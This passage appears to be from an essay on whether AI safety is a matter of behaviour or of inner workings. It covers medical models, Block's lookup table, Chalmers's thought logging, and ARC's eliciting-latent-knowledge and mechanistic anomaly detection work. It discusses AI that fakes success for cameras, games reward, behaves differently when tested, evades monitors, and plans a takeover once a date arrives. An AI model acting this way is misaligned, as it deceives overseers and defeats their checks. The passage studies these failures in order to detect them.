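The graphs again showed asthma lowering the risk, and they showed the same pattern for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, probably for similar reasons. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a later account, adds heart disease. It says the 1990s network had probably learned the patterns for chest pain and heart disease too, but that nobody knew because the rule-learning method had missed them.

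London's response is that the network correctly predicted what it was built to predict, since asthmatics were at lower risk given the care that patients normally receive. The mistake would have been to use this prediction to decide who needs care, a task for which nobody had validated the system. Habli (2025), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, calls this kind of gap between what people want from a system and the specification its developers use "under-specificity". The gap is a fault in the behavioural specification, and in principle a trial could find it by letting the model decide who goes home and counting the deaths. But some patients in the trial might die because of the model's decisions. The trial could also miss a danger to a small group. If it included 100 pregnant women and none died, it would rule out only death rates above about 3% for that group.

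The team could also have run a simpler behavioural test by giving the network the same patient twice, with and without asthma, and comparing the answers. With only 46 features, they could have changed each one in turn and asked a doctor whether the effect made sense. That would have uncovered much of what the graphs revealed, without the team having to look inside the network. The method works because each input means something to a doctor. It is much less useful for an X-ray, where the inputs are millions of pixels and no single one represents asthma.

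Being able to read the model did not give the researchers the right value for asthma either. The records couldn't show what happens to asthmatics who stay at home, so a doctor would have to choose it. If the researchers deleted the asthma feature and retrained the model, related features could take over some of its effect. Caruana and colleagues warn that their graphs show correlations, and that adding or removing features would change the other graphs.

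### Equal scores, different behaviour

Retraining the pneumonia model on the same records would probably have produced the asthma rule every time, because the rule was in the data. Other flaws appear in some training runs and not others. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that score about equally well on held-out data. Which of these models the developer gets depends on chance.

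Researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, on the same photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, which determines the starting weights, among other things. On ordinary photographs held out from training, their accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of those photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs barely predicted how well it would do on the pixelated ones compared with the other copies.

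These are old models, and heavy pixelation is a severe test. A larger network trained on far more images averaged 55.5% on it, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, still several times its spread on ordinary photographs. Better models had reduced the problem but not removed it. *VAR* (2025), a paper on tools for comparing such models, cites theoretical work showing that any finite dataset will leave several models that look equally good.

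D'Amour and colleagues found the same thing in medical systems. They trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease, again differing only in the seed, and tested them on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. The models' accuracy varied more on those images than on the ordinary test. Two of the models gave similarly reliable probabilities for the four familiar cameras but behaved very differently on the new one. The researchers also trained 15 models to predict kidney injury from hospital records. When they shifted the recorded times of day and removed some blood tests, two models that differed only in the seed each changed many of their decisions, mostly for different patients.

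These results weaken the comparison with drugs. The FDA checks composition and manufacture so that later tablets contain the same substance the trial tested. Two models trained with the same data and code don't have that kind of sameness, and D'Amour and colleagues say that a test result should count only for the trained model that produced it. A hospital can solve part of the problem without understanding how the model works, by running an exact copy of the tested file and repeating the tests after every update.

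They also recommend tests more than explanations. Their "stress tests" use inputs chosen to probe a particular weakness, such as a new camera or a different patient group, and check only the outputs. But someone has to think of the weakness first, and good performance on one stress test is often a poor guide to performance on another. An explanation could help by suggesting which test to run, even if it is never part of the approval.

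### Rudin's case for models that people can read

Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, developers should build a model that people can read from the start, rather than an opaque one with an explanation attached. She proposes that if many models score equally well, one of them may be easy to understand.

Rudin objects to attached explanations because they are usually second models that imitate the first. A perfect imitation would make the original unnecessary, and one that agrees with it 90% of the time is wrong about the other 10%. The imitation may also use different information. For example, a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal record may be easy to imitate with one that uses race, because the three are correlated. The explanation would then wrongly suggest that the original uses race. For image models, developers often display a map of the regions that influenced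 the answer, but Rudin shows a photograph of a dog for which the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same.

Rudin calls it a myth that readable models are less accurate when the data consist of meaningful features, like those in the pneumonia records. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict rearrest, which requires more than 130 pieces of information. On data from one Florida county, a list of three rules using age, sex and number of past offences was about as accurate. The length of the COMPAS form also makes mistakes more likely. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

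Theory also suggests that there are more such cases. The Rashomon set is the set of models that perform nearly as well as the best one. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) reports that, under weak assumptions, a large Rashomon set must contain a simple model. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) adds that noisy data tend to produce large sets, and concludes that opaque models have no performance advantage. Noise helps simple models compete because it hides the fine distinctions that only a complicated model could draw. The conclusion is plausible for hospital records, and the pneumonia results fit it, but it is less secure for images. *Interpretable Machine Learning* reports that some image networks that compare a picture with stored examples are as accurate as ordinary ones, but a reader still has to trust the network's measure of similarity between pictures.

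Rudin suggests a rule that would forbid an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate readable one exists. A milder version would require anyone introducing an opaque model to report how accurate the readable alternatives are. The first rule would not deprive the patients London is concerned about of any accuracy, so Rudin and London disagree mostly about how often an equally accurate readable model exists. Nobody has built one for today's large language models, so even Rudin's stricter rule would not exclude them.

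### Which AI systems a trial can cover

Regulators accept opaque clinical AI in practice, though often on less evidence than London wants. By January 2025, the FDA had authorised more than 1,000 medical devices that use AI. Most were authorised as substantially equivalent to a device already on sale, which usually does not require a new clinical trial. In draft guidance that month, the FDA recommended that manufacturers report performance for different groups of patients and plan how to monitor it after release. US law does give readable systems one advantage: since 2016, some software that advises clinicians has been exempt from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, the clinician can independently review the basis for its advice. The maker of an opaque system cannot use this exemption but can still apply for authorisation.

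Much of the current debate is about whether a clinician makes the final decision. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a 2025 review of arguments on both sides, finds a compelling case against opaque systems that act on their own, but not against all opaque medical AI. A doctor would probably overrule a program that recommended sending an asthmatic with pneumonia home, but may have no comparable way to spot a mistake when looking at a scan. McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence explainability*, note that clinicians may want an explanation of a particular prediction before they act on it, but that an explanation that looks more complete than it is will create unjustified trust.

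A drug trial is good evidence about future patients if they resemble the patients in the trial and if the drug works the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. An unchanging program that grades eye scans can come close to meeting both conditions if the clinic's cameras and patients are of the kinds covered by the trial. It needs a new test if the clinic switches to a different kind of camera. Trial results are a less reliable guide for a program that helps decide who receives treatment, because doctors' decisions change once they start using it, and so do the outcomes it is supposed to predict. General-purpose chatbots fail the first condition more seriously. Habli observes that developers often deliberately avoid giving such models a defined purpose or setting, which leaves testers with no definite population of uses to sample.

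Drugs meet the second condition so easily that trial designers rarely mention it. Designers hide the treatment assignments from patients and doctors, because people may behave differently if they know who is getting the real treatment, but a drug cannot recognise a trial. If an AI system could, and behaved differently in it, its testers would have to hide the trial from the system as well, and they could not be sure they had succeeded without knowing what the system responds to.

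## A machine that answers from a table

Trials and tests only sample a system's behaviour, so a system that passes them may still fail on inputs they left out. Philosophers have considered a simpler case, in which a system responds well to every possible input. If the inner workings of such a system still mattered, correct behaviour would not be enough, even in principle. The best-known example of such a system is in Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981).

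### How the machine works

Block was writing about the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. Block supposes the test lasts an hour. People can type only so much in that time, so the number of possible conversations is finite. He imagines a huge team of programmers who pick out every conversation in which one party's replies make sense throughout, and record them on tape. To keep the replies consistent, the team might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

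When the judge types a sentence, A, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. The judge types C. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one, and types its fourth sentence. In a more compact version, the programmers choose a single reply to each thing the judge could say at each point. The conversations then form a tree, and the machine just follows the branch that matches what the judge types.

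This machine replies sensibly to anything, yet Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because a programmer thought of every reply in advance. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The man's moves are brilliant, but they are no evidence that he is good at chess. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a view he calls psychologism. He thinks two systems could behave identically in every possible situation and still differ in intelligence. His view of intelligence is parallel to the constitutive claim about safety.

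Psychologism allows that a being can be intelligent without thinking as humans do. Block accepts that Martians with very different mental processes could be intelligent, and rules out only processes as elementary as searching a list. He also says the machine would be just as unintelligent if the same tape had come into existence by a cosmic accident, so its lack of intelligence does not depend on its having had programmers.

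### The size of the table

Suppose a conversation is 100 words long and each word comes from a vocabulary of 10,000. There are 10,000^100, or 10^400, possible sequences. Most are nonsense, but an hour-long conversation would also have many more than 100 words. Block roughly estimates that there are 10^15 meaningful 20-word sentences. An hour-long test might contain 100 of them, which makes (10^15)^100, or 10^1500, possible conversations. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, estimates that the judge could type about 10^367 different messages at a single turn. Over fifty turns, that makes more than 10^18,000 branches. By his figures, the observable universe contains only about 10^185 cubes whose sides are one Planck length, a distance far smaller than an atom.

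Block does not think it matters that nobody could build the machine. He is attacking a theory of what intelligence is, and such a theory has to be true of every possible machine, whether or not anyone could build it.

Others think the size matters a great deal. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) describes critics' reply to John Searle, who had also argued that a program could pass the test without understanding. The critics agreed that a giant table would understand nothing, but said that a compact, efficient program could pass only if it represented abstract concepts and could learn and reason. The paper presents this reply as very interesting but takes no position on whether a program's efficiency can determine whether it has a mind.

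McDermott questions the toaster comparison. If scientists write a program that models a human mind, an automatic procedure could in principle convert it into a table that gives the same replies. The table would be an optimised version of an intelligent program, and McDermott argues that anyone who credits the original with mental states should credit the table with them too. So Block's conclusion is less certain than it first appears, even about intelligence.

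### From intelligence to safety

Now suppose the programmers also remove every harmful reply. They can catch dangerous instructions spread over several messages because each entry records the whole conversation up to that point. No input can then produce a harmful reply, so it seems reasonable to call the machine safe, even though it has no values and does not know what harm is. This is strong evidence against the constitutive claim.

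McDermott points out that the machine passes the Turing test only if the judges can't compare notes, since they might notice that one table was behind all the conversations. A behavioural specification that covers only single conversations has a similar gap, because a user could get half of a dangerous recipe in one conversation and the rest in another, although each half is harmless alone. It should have covered combinations of conversations, and knowing how the machine looks up its replies would not fix that omission.

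A defender of the constitutive claim might say that the table is safe because of its inner workings, since a list has no bad motives. We can test this by imagining that the programmers store a harmful reply beside every harmless one and build the machine so that it can never read the harmful replies. The machine now contains a vast amount of terrible advice, but its users are in no more danger than before. Any fear that a fault will one day expose the harmful replies is a fear about future outputs, as it was with Program C, which works out a dangerous setting and then discards it.

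Calling a system intelligent gives it credit for what it does, while its safety depends on what happens to other people. The man who copies the grandmasters' moves deserves no credit for them, but his opponents still have to respond to them.

### Real systems have to compress

Nobody could write or check such a table, so a real chatbot must produce its replies from far less information. A network with a trillion 16-bit weights stores 1.6 × 10^13 bits. If it has to handle 10^400 conversations, that is more than 10^386 conversations per bit, so it needs rules that each cover an enormous number of cases. McDermott reports that two researchers, Dowe and Hajek, proposed adding to the Turing test a requirement that the program be of reasonable size.

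In one of McDermott's examples of compression, the judge says, "My name is Pradeep", and later asks the machine to repeat the name. A full table needs a separate set of branches for every possible name, but a compact program can store whatever comes after "My name is" and repeat it when asked.

Suppose a user types a threat in place of the name. The compact program will store the threat and repeat it, although no programmer wrote or approved that reply. Another compact program might first check the text against a list of names. Both programs behave the same way for Pradeep, Fred and Michio, so a test that used only ordinary names would not distinguish them. They differ on other inputs because they compress the table in different ways.

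This supports the evidential claim and also shows when an explanation is useful. An inspector who understands perfectly that Block's machine reads out stored replies still has to read every entry to find out which replies are harmful. An inspector who understands the compact program's one short rule can predict what it will do with any text. Understanding can replace testing only to the extent that a system compresses its behaviour into rules, which every practical chatbot has to do. Like the filter in front of the water heater's Program B, a filter that blocked threats would also protect users, provided that it could recognise threats.

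### The shopkeeper's reasons

Some philosophers think the reasons behind good behaviour matter in themselves. In his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant describes a shopkeeper who never overcharges, so even a child can buy from him as safely as anyone else. The shopkeeper is honest because honesty is good for business. Kant says the shopkeeper does what duty requires, but his honesty has no moral worth because duty is not his motive.

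This is a judgement about the shopkeeper, not about the risk to the child. His motive matters to his customers if honesty might stop paying, for example when a tourist who will never return walks in and nobody else is watching. Knowing why he is honest then helps to predict whether he will cheat. If honesty always paid, his customers would be as safe as those of a shopkeeper who acted from duty, though we might admire him less.

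Philip Pettit's account of honesty includes those other occasions. In *Restating the claims*, a reply to critics of his 2015 book *The Robust Demands of the Good*, he says that goods such as love, honesty and respect require a person to produce a certain effect now and to be someone who would also produce it in a range of other circumstances. According to a review of the book, each of these "rich" goods robustly provides a "thin" good. Honesty, for instance, robustly provides truth-telling, and respect provides restraint. Someone who tells me the truth today but would lie if it became slightly inconvenient has given me the thin good without the rich one.

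Safety is plausibly similar. People want a system that would not harm them if circumstances changed, as well as one that hasn't harmed them so far. But a behavioural specification can require this by covering every input the system could meet. The complete table of harmless replies satisfies that specification because it has an entry for each circumstance.

*Making Good 1*, a University of Oxford abstract for a lecture on robust demands, goes further and holds that the good of robust concern comes from a person's virtuous dispositions and not just their actions, so that virtue creates value in its own right. If that is true, a friend provides something that a perfectly reliable machine does not. This may well be right about friendship, but it is harder to see what safety benefit a user of the table would be missing.

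### Responsiveness to reasons

Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, makes a similar argument directly about AI. He uses a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza about when people are morally responsible for what they do. On this theory, people can be responsible even if prior causes determine all their actions, but they must have "guidance control", which means acting through a mechanism that is their own and responds to reasons. In Spizzirri's summary, an agent with guidance control recognises what is morally relevant in a situation and reacts appropriately, would respond differently if the reasons were different, and keeps coherent values across contexts.

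Spizzirri compares a calculator that works out "1+1" with a table that returns the same answer without adding. He then turns to chatbots, which developers commonly train to score highly on a reward model that predicts which answers people will prefer. Spizzirri argues that a chatbot trained this way responds to the scores rather than to moral reasons. It will behave like a system that responds to moral reasons in the situations covered in training, but not necessarily elsewhere.

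However, if the two systems behave differently elsewhere, the difference is behavioural, and the argument supports the evidential claim. A table of sums is worse than a calculator because it runs out of entries. If it never ran out, anyone who just wanted correct answers could use either.

Spizzirri cites experiments in which models that behaved well in conversation pursued harmful objectives once they had tools and could act persistently. They show that good behaviour in one setting may not carry over to another, but not that responsiveness to reasons would have prevented the failures. Fischer and Ravizza's theory is about responsibility, and a responsible person can do terrible things. A murderer who understood the reasons against murder is responsible partly because he could have acted on them. Spizzirri's list excludes the murderer by requiring appropriate reactions, but that makes it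 partly true by definition that a system with guidance control will behave well in new situations. He also concedes that verifying that a system's values are genuine would be at least as hard if developers let them emerge through interaction instead of specifying them.

His main argument is that no fixed statement of human values can be adequate. Records of what people choose do not show what they ought to choose, since the same choice could express a moral commitment, a whim or a misunderstanding. Values such as liberty and equality conflict, and he follows Isaiah Berlin in denying that any single scale can rank them. The meaning of a value can also change once a system is in use. For example, "transparency" might mean giving clear explanations at first, but that definition becomes inadequate if systems learn to give clear explanations that misdescribe how they work.

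Anyone who has to specify which outputs are acceptable faces these serious difficulties, but so would anyone specifying inner workings, because they would have to say which reasons are the right ones. Spizzirri concludes that current methods have great practical value but cannot guarantee good behaviour as systems become more capable and meet new situations.

### The reply that all this is still behaviour

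Turing wanted to replace the question of whether machines can think with the question of whether they can pass his test. In a passage Block quotes, Turing grants that a machine might fail the test because it thinks very differently from a person. He adds that this objection need not trouble us if a machine passes. McDermott notes that Turing called his question "near enough for our present purposes" in a 1952 radio discussion, which suggests Turing was not trying to define thinking.

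Daniel Dennett developed a related view about beliefs and desires. We can predict a chess computer's next move by assuming that it wants to win and knows the rules, without knowing anything about its circuits. Dennett calls this taking the intentional stance. He holds that a system whose behaviour we can reliably predict this way really does have beliefs and desires.

A follower of Turing or Dennett can answer most of the arguments about reasons by pointing out that the inner difference leads to a difference in what the system would do. Only the self-interested shopkeeper would cheat the tourist. The chatbot that follows reward scores would, in some situation, do something harmful that one responding to moral reasons would refuse to do. A specification that covers enough situations will therefore cover the inner difference too.

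Block's table is a problem for behaviourism as a theory of intelligence, because the table does the right thing in every situation and still seems stupid. At a conference in 1978, Dennett suggested adding a requirement that an intelligent system avoid an exponential explosion of search, in which each extra step multiplies the resources the system needs. Block replied that adding this requirement means giving up behaviourism, because it restricts internal processing. A behaviourist about safety doesn't need the requirement and can accept that the complete table is safe.

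But nobody can observe what a system would do in every possible situation. A specification can require the shopkeeper to be honest when nobody is watching, but an inspector still has to find out whether he would be. The behaviourist reply answers the constitutive claim well but does not weaken the evidential one.

### Interpreting a system by what it believes and wants

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) proposes that researchers work out what AI systems believe and want, using their internal computations as well as their behaviour. Philosophers call beliefs and desires propositional attitudes because each is an attitude to a proposition, such as that it is hot outside. Chalmers argues that knowing which concepts are active in a network is not enough, because "kill" and "humans" could be active in a system that represents "kill humans" or in one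 that represents "don't kill humans". A system that believes a war has begun is also very different from one that has war as its goal. To avoid disputes about whether AI systems have minds, he uses a notion of attitude broad enough to apply to a thermostat, which represents the current temperature and has a target temperature as its goal.

His long-term goal is "thought logging", in which a separate program records a system's important attitudes as they change. A chess program's log might list the goal of winning, 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move.

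Chalmers has several reasons for not relying on behaviour alone. He contrasts Donald Davidson and David Lewis, two philosophers who asked how we could work out a stranger's beliefs and desires from scratch. Davidson allowed the interpreter to use only the stranger's behaviour, whereas Lewis allowed every physical fact about the stranger. Nobody has that much information about a human brain, but researchers can have nearly complete information about an AI system's computations, and there is no obvious reason to ignore it.

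Behaviour may also fit more than one interpretation. Chalmers notes that theories that define a state's content by how the system uses it often leave that content indeterminate. Suppose a chatbot correctly tells someone to press on a bleeding wound. It may want the patient to live and believe that pressure helps, or want the patient to die and believe, wrongly, that pressure is fatal. If it wants the patient to die, it will become dangerous as soon as someone corrects its medical knowledge. More questions would probably reveal the difference, but the tester would have to think of asking them.

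Researchers can already identify some belief-like states. In one experiment that Chalmers describes, they found activity in a middle layer of a language model that helped it complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". After they edited that layer, the model said "Rome" and advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower. But it did not answer "the Eiffel Tower" when prompted with "Rome has a tower called", so the edit had not given it an ordinary belief about where the tower is. In another experiment, researchers used a probe to read the position of the pieces from the activity of a network that played Othello. When they altered that activity to represent a different position, the network made moves that suited the new position.

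The Othello result is the more convincing of the two because the model's internal activity both carried information about the board and guided its moves. But such probes do not obviously work for goals, which a safety inspector would most want to know.

Chalmers expects that a sophisticated system could find many ways to evade thought logging, and he does not claim that his proposal would make AI safe. He says that a description of a system's algorithm will often predict its behaviour better than a description of its beliefs and goals. On many theories, what a state represents depends partly on the system's surroundings, so even complete access to its internals might not be enough to determine what it believes.

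### When the specification itself mentions beliefs

The constitutive claim is most plausible when a specification forbids something partly defined by a state of mind, such as lying. Williams and colleagues explain that, on the usual philosophical definition, people lie only if they do not believe what they say. Two chatbots could therefore make the same false statement with only one of them lying, so whether a system complies with the rule "never lie" depends partly on what it believes. Developers could instead forbid statements that predictably mislead users, a behavioural requirement that would prevent the same harm. Someone who thinks that a lie wrongs people even when it does them no harm will want the original rule, but their reason concerns the value of honesty rather than the system's safety.

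Williams and colleagues also imagine three mechanisms that conceal information. One hides dangerous capabilities from regulators, another withholds the home addresses of public figures, and the third sends users who report severe chest pain to emergency care instead of offering a diagnosis. A detector that looked only for concealment might flag all three, although only the first is a threat. To tell them apart, an inspector has to consider what they hide, from whom, and what happens as a result.

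So the philosophical arguments give little support to the constitutive claim about safety, even if Block is right about intelligence. The shopkeeper's motive and the chatbot's reward scores matter to other people because of what they imply about future behaviour, which favours the evidential claim. The regulatory claim also depends on what developers can deliver, and Chalmers wrote in early 2025 that there were no broad and reliable techniques for logging a system's attitudes. A log made with the methods he reviewed would be incomplete, and a regulator might not be able to tell whether it left out a dangerous goal.

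## The diamond in the vault and the demand for the same reason

Block's programmers could make his conversation machine safe because they could read every reply and see which ones were harmful. The results of an AI's actions are not always so easy to judge. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that does theoretical research on AI safety, gives an example in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022). Suppose an AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of cameras. It considers plans for operating the vault's defences, predicts very accurately what the cameras would show under each plan, and chooses one under which they would show the diamond undisturbed.

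Some of those plans keep thieves out. Others let a thief swap the diamond for a fake or feed the cameras a false picture. The owner sees only the pictures and can't tell these plans apart.

More testing would not help the vault's owner much, because the owner could watch the very case that goes wrong and notice nothing. With Program B, the faulty water-heater controller, anyone who tries the input 734,512 sees the forbidden 95 degrees. Neyman (2023), in *Heuristic Arguments*, recalls a small-scale example of a failure that was hard to see. OpenAI tried to train a robot arm to grasp a ball, and the arm learned to place itself in front of the camera so that it only appeared to grasp it. A second camera at another angle would have exposed the trick, but Neyman, who works at ARC, thinks a sufficiently advanced AI could learn to exploit loopholes in whatever oversight people set up.

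### Matching the model's ontology to ours

The owner could change the requirement from "the cameras show a diamond" to "the diamond is in the vault". This is what the owner wanted all along, and it is still a behavioural requirement because it concerns the effects of the system's actions. But it is hard to tell whether a given plan meets it.

The AI model probably has the information. To predict that the cameras will show a diamond after a theft, it has to predict that the thief will leave a fake. ARC calls the problem of getting a model to report such information eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK.

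One could train the model to answer the question "Is the diamond in the vault?" on cases where people know the answer, but two ways of answering would score equally well. The model could report what it has worked out about the diamond, which ARC calls direct translation, or predict what a person watching the cameras would say, which ARC calls human simulation. The answers differ only when the person is fooled, and people can't label those cases correctly.

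It would be better to look inside the model for the diamond itself. This requires matching the model's ontology, the set of objects and properties it uses to represent the world, to the owner's. The owner thinks in terms of diamonds and thieves. ARC points out that a simple model might do the same, but that a more complex one might track light reflecting from atoms, with no separate item for the diamond. Until someone can say which pattern in the model corresponds to the diamond, the owner can write down the better requirement but can't check it. (Engineers who write a requirement in terms of a formal world model, a mathematical description of a system's surroundings, also have to connect its terms to real things.)

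### What "the diamond is there" leaves out

Even when the ontologies match, the requirement "the diamond is in the vault" specifies only what should exist, not how the diamond got there. If the model represents a diamond as an arrangement of atoms, a plan to let a thief take it and then build a perfect replica in its place would satisfy the requirement.

Another post from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), *Finding gliders in the game of life*, explains why this matters. Someone who asks an AI to move them somewhere does not want it to kill them and create a perfect copy at the destination, even though that would put the right arrangement of atoms in the right place. The diamond's owner could also require that the diamond be the original and never leave the vault. The specification would then be longer but still behavioural, so the example doesn't show that safety is partly a matter of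 the system's inner workings. But the owner would have to think of every such condition in advance.

The description also leaves out how anyone could tell whether it is true. "The diamond is in the vault" can be false even when every instrument the owner trusts indicates that the diamond is there.

### Checking for the usual reason

ARC's proposal tries to avoid locating the diamond in the model's ontology. It starts with the predicted pictures, which form a very specific pattern. Millions of pixels have to look like a diamond, the views from different angles have to agree, and the object has to stay the same over time. Something in the model must account for this pattern.

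The researchers first collect training cases in which the diamond appears safe and really is. They then try to explain, in terms of the model's weights and inputs, why it so often predicts pictures of a safe diamond. If the model works like a physics simulation, the explanation might be that light keeps reflecting into the cameras from a stable arrangement of atoms. When a new plan also leads to pictures of a safe diamond, they check whether the same explanation accounts for them, and flag the plan if it does not.

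If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, the pictures still match, but the arrangement of atoms has not been stable. If someone tampers with the cameras, the pictures no longer come from light reflecting off the diamond. Even a replica perfect down to the atom fails the check, because atoms in a diamond usually stay in place when small disturbances can't dislodge them, whereas here the thief disturbed the arrangement enormously and then carefully restored it.

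ARC calls this mechanistic anomaly detection. It looks for unusual ways of getting from input to output, whereas ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs or outputs. The mechanistic method can therefore pass a strange input and flag an ordinary-looking one.

In practice an explanation would have many parts, and tampering might be one of them, because a good model assigns some probability to tampering even if it never happened in training.

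| Why the model predicts a safe-looking diamond | Share of training effect |
|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 97% |
| A locked door stops the thief | 2.94% |
| An alarm scares the thief away | 0.05% |
| Someone tampers with the cameras | 0.01% |

Nobody has labelled the parts like this inside a real model, so the researchers don't know which one is tampering. ARC suggests they choose a small number ε, say 0.1%, that is larger than the total share of bad reasons. They may then drop any parts of the explanation, as long as the rest still accounts for at least 1 − ε of the training effect, here 99.9%. If any of these reduced explanations fails to account for a new case, they flag that case.

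They can't drop the locked door, because only 97.06% would remain. They can drop tampering, because 99.99% remains, so they will flag any case that depends on it. They can also drop the alarm, so they will also flag cases in which an alarm saved the diamond. ARC considers these false positives manageable, since a smaller ε would remove some of them.

The method also depends on how researchers may divide an explanation. Suppose they could split every part into one half for rainy days and one for dry days. If rain was rare enough in training, they could drop the rainy halves and would then flag every plan carried out in the rain. Almost any new case has some rare property, so they could end up flagging everything. ARC wants the parts to behave like terms in a sum, which would prevent arbitrary splits, but has not shown how to guarantee this.

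### A glider between two sensors

ARC illustrates the method with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that, in empty space, reappears one cell further along a diagonal after four steps.

Imagine scientists who can't see the grid and don't know the rules. They have two sensors, A and B, 25 cells apart on a diagonal, and each fires when its own cell is alive. In ARC's made-up figures, each sensor fires on 0.1% of steps. If the sensors were independent, A would fire and B would fire exactly 100 steps later on 0.1% × 0.1%, or 0.0001%, of steps. This happens on 0.01% of steps, a hundred times as often.

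The scientists train a model that reproduces this pattern. Suppose the model fills a grid at random, with 10% of cells alive, and applies the rules. To explain the pattern, ARC uses a heuristic argument, which estimates the result of a computation by following its steps and treating quantities as independent unless there is a known reason for them to be related (the "presumption of independence"). A heuristic argument is weaker than a proof, because noticing an overlooked connection can overturn the estimate, but it can be used on computations about which nobody can prove anything useful.

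For example, suppose each cell starts out alive with probability 10%, independently of the others. The chance that exactly three of a cell's eight neighbours are alive is about 3.3%, and the chance that exactly two are is about 14.9%. A dead cell needs three live neighbours to be alive at the next step, and a live cell needs two or three, so the chance that a cell is alive after one step is 0.9 × 3.3% + 0.1 × (14.9% + 3.3%), or about 5%. This is correct because the cells started out independent. Repeating the calculation for the second step gives roughly 0.75%, which is much too low because nearby cells are now correlated.

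This argument also treats the two sensors as independent, so it can't explain why B so often fires 100 steps after A. A better argument includes gliders. ARC puts the chance that a glider starts at a given cell at about 0.004%. This fits the fact that a glider has four shapes, each of which needs five particular cells to be alive, with probability 0.1^5, or one in 100,000. If nothing blocks its path, a glider that passes A reaches B after 25 × 4 = 100 steps. The argument now predicts the pattern on about 0.004% of steps, which is 40 times the rate for coincidences. That is still less than half of the 0.01% that the scientists observed, partly because the argument ignores gliders that form later.

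When the scientists see the pattern again, they can check whether the explanation covers it by asking whether the five cells of a glider appeared and the path was clear. If two separate gliders happened to hit A and B at the right times, the explanation doesn't cover it, although the sensor readings are identical.

### Explanations that no person reads

The scientists could read this argument and discover what a glider is. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) doesn't expect anyone to do the same for a network with trillions of parameters. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes explanations in a formal language, which an algorithm would read. These explanations might be as long as the network and just as incomprehensible. For the glider, a short program could check the five cells and the path without anyone understanding what they mean, and it would sort the cases as well as a scientist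 who understood them.

Such an explanation still supports predictions about untested situations, as the evidential claim requires. But it would not help Lucie, who wants to know why she was refused a mortgage.

It also creates a difficulty for regulators, because an inspector can't judge an unreadable explanation by reading it. ARC doesn't require the algorithm that uses an explanation to verify it either. In the version meant for trained networks, a second algorithm builds the explanation while the network trains, and the resulting estimates are guaranteed to be accurate on average. The inspector would have to trust or check this procedure instead of the explanation it produced.

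Inspecting the finished network might not be enough to explain it. According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing useful beyond its inputs and outputs. Nobody could explain a network whose weights had been scrambled this way. ARC therefore plans to watch training and record each structure as it forms. A rule based on this approach might have to give inspectors access to training as well as the weights.

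### When a good outcome has a new reason

Suppose nobody tried to steal the diamond during training. Later a thief arrives, and the AI stops him with a clever defence. The diamond is safe, but for a new reason, so the method may flag the defence just as it flags tampering. The same thing happens in the Game of Life if the gliders come from a "glider gun", a pattern that emits them one after another, because these are real gliders that did not form in the usual way.

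This is a serious problem because people want capable AI systems partly for their new solutions. ARC proposes using two instruments, such as a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. If the AI stops the thief, the diamond's presence causes both readings. If a thief fakes both readings, they don't share that cause. ARC would therefore look for the latest cause that the two readings share, and require only the steps after it to be the usual ones.

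The researchers look for a reduced explanation that accounts for the usual agreement between camera and plate in training and for each instrument's reading in the new case. They then ask whether it can do so without accounting for the agreement between the two new readings. It can't if the diamond is there, because the explanation of each reading goes through the diamond's presence, which is also what makes the readings agree in training. If a thief has tampered with both instruments, the explanation can leave out the agreement by explaining each false reading separately. ARC called this plausible in 2022 but put it aside until it had a better account of what an explanation is.

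A new cancer drug raises the same issue. No patient in the training data recovered because of this drug, so a recovery would happen for a new reason. But the patient's scans should still be clear and blood tests normal for the usual reason, that the patient is healthy, and the method could check this. This seems a good answer for outcomes with many familiar signs, such as health. It is less convincing for a machine unlike anything built before, because its safety may have no ordinary link to anything people could measure.

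In a 2023 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Mark Xu of ARC argued that harmless novelty would rarely set off alarms if conditions stayed the same. After a million clean training cases, about one new case in a million should involve a mechanism that never appeared in training. For changed conditions, he relied on the idea that a system can apply a familiar method to unfamiliar material. A model that has learned to add should not trigger an alarm when it adds larger numbers than before, because it adds them in the same way.

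Filan's counterexample was an AI that plans every day to behave well until day 50 and then take over. On day 50 it carries out the plan it has had all along, so its reasoning is not obviously new. Xu replied that the explanation of its good behaviour in training depends on the check "is it before day 50?" always passing. On day 50 the check fails, so the explanation no longer applies. But he acknowledged that the same rule could flag a harmless model the first time it encounters the year 2024.

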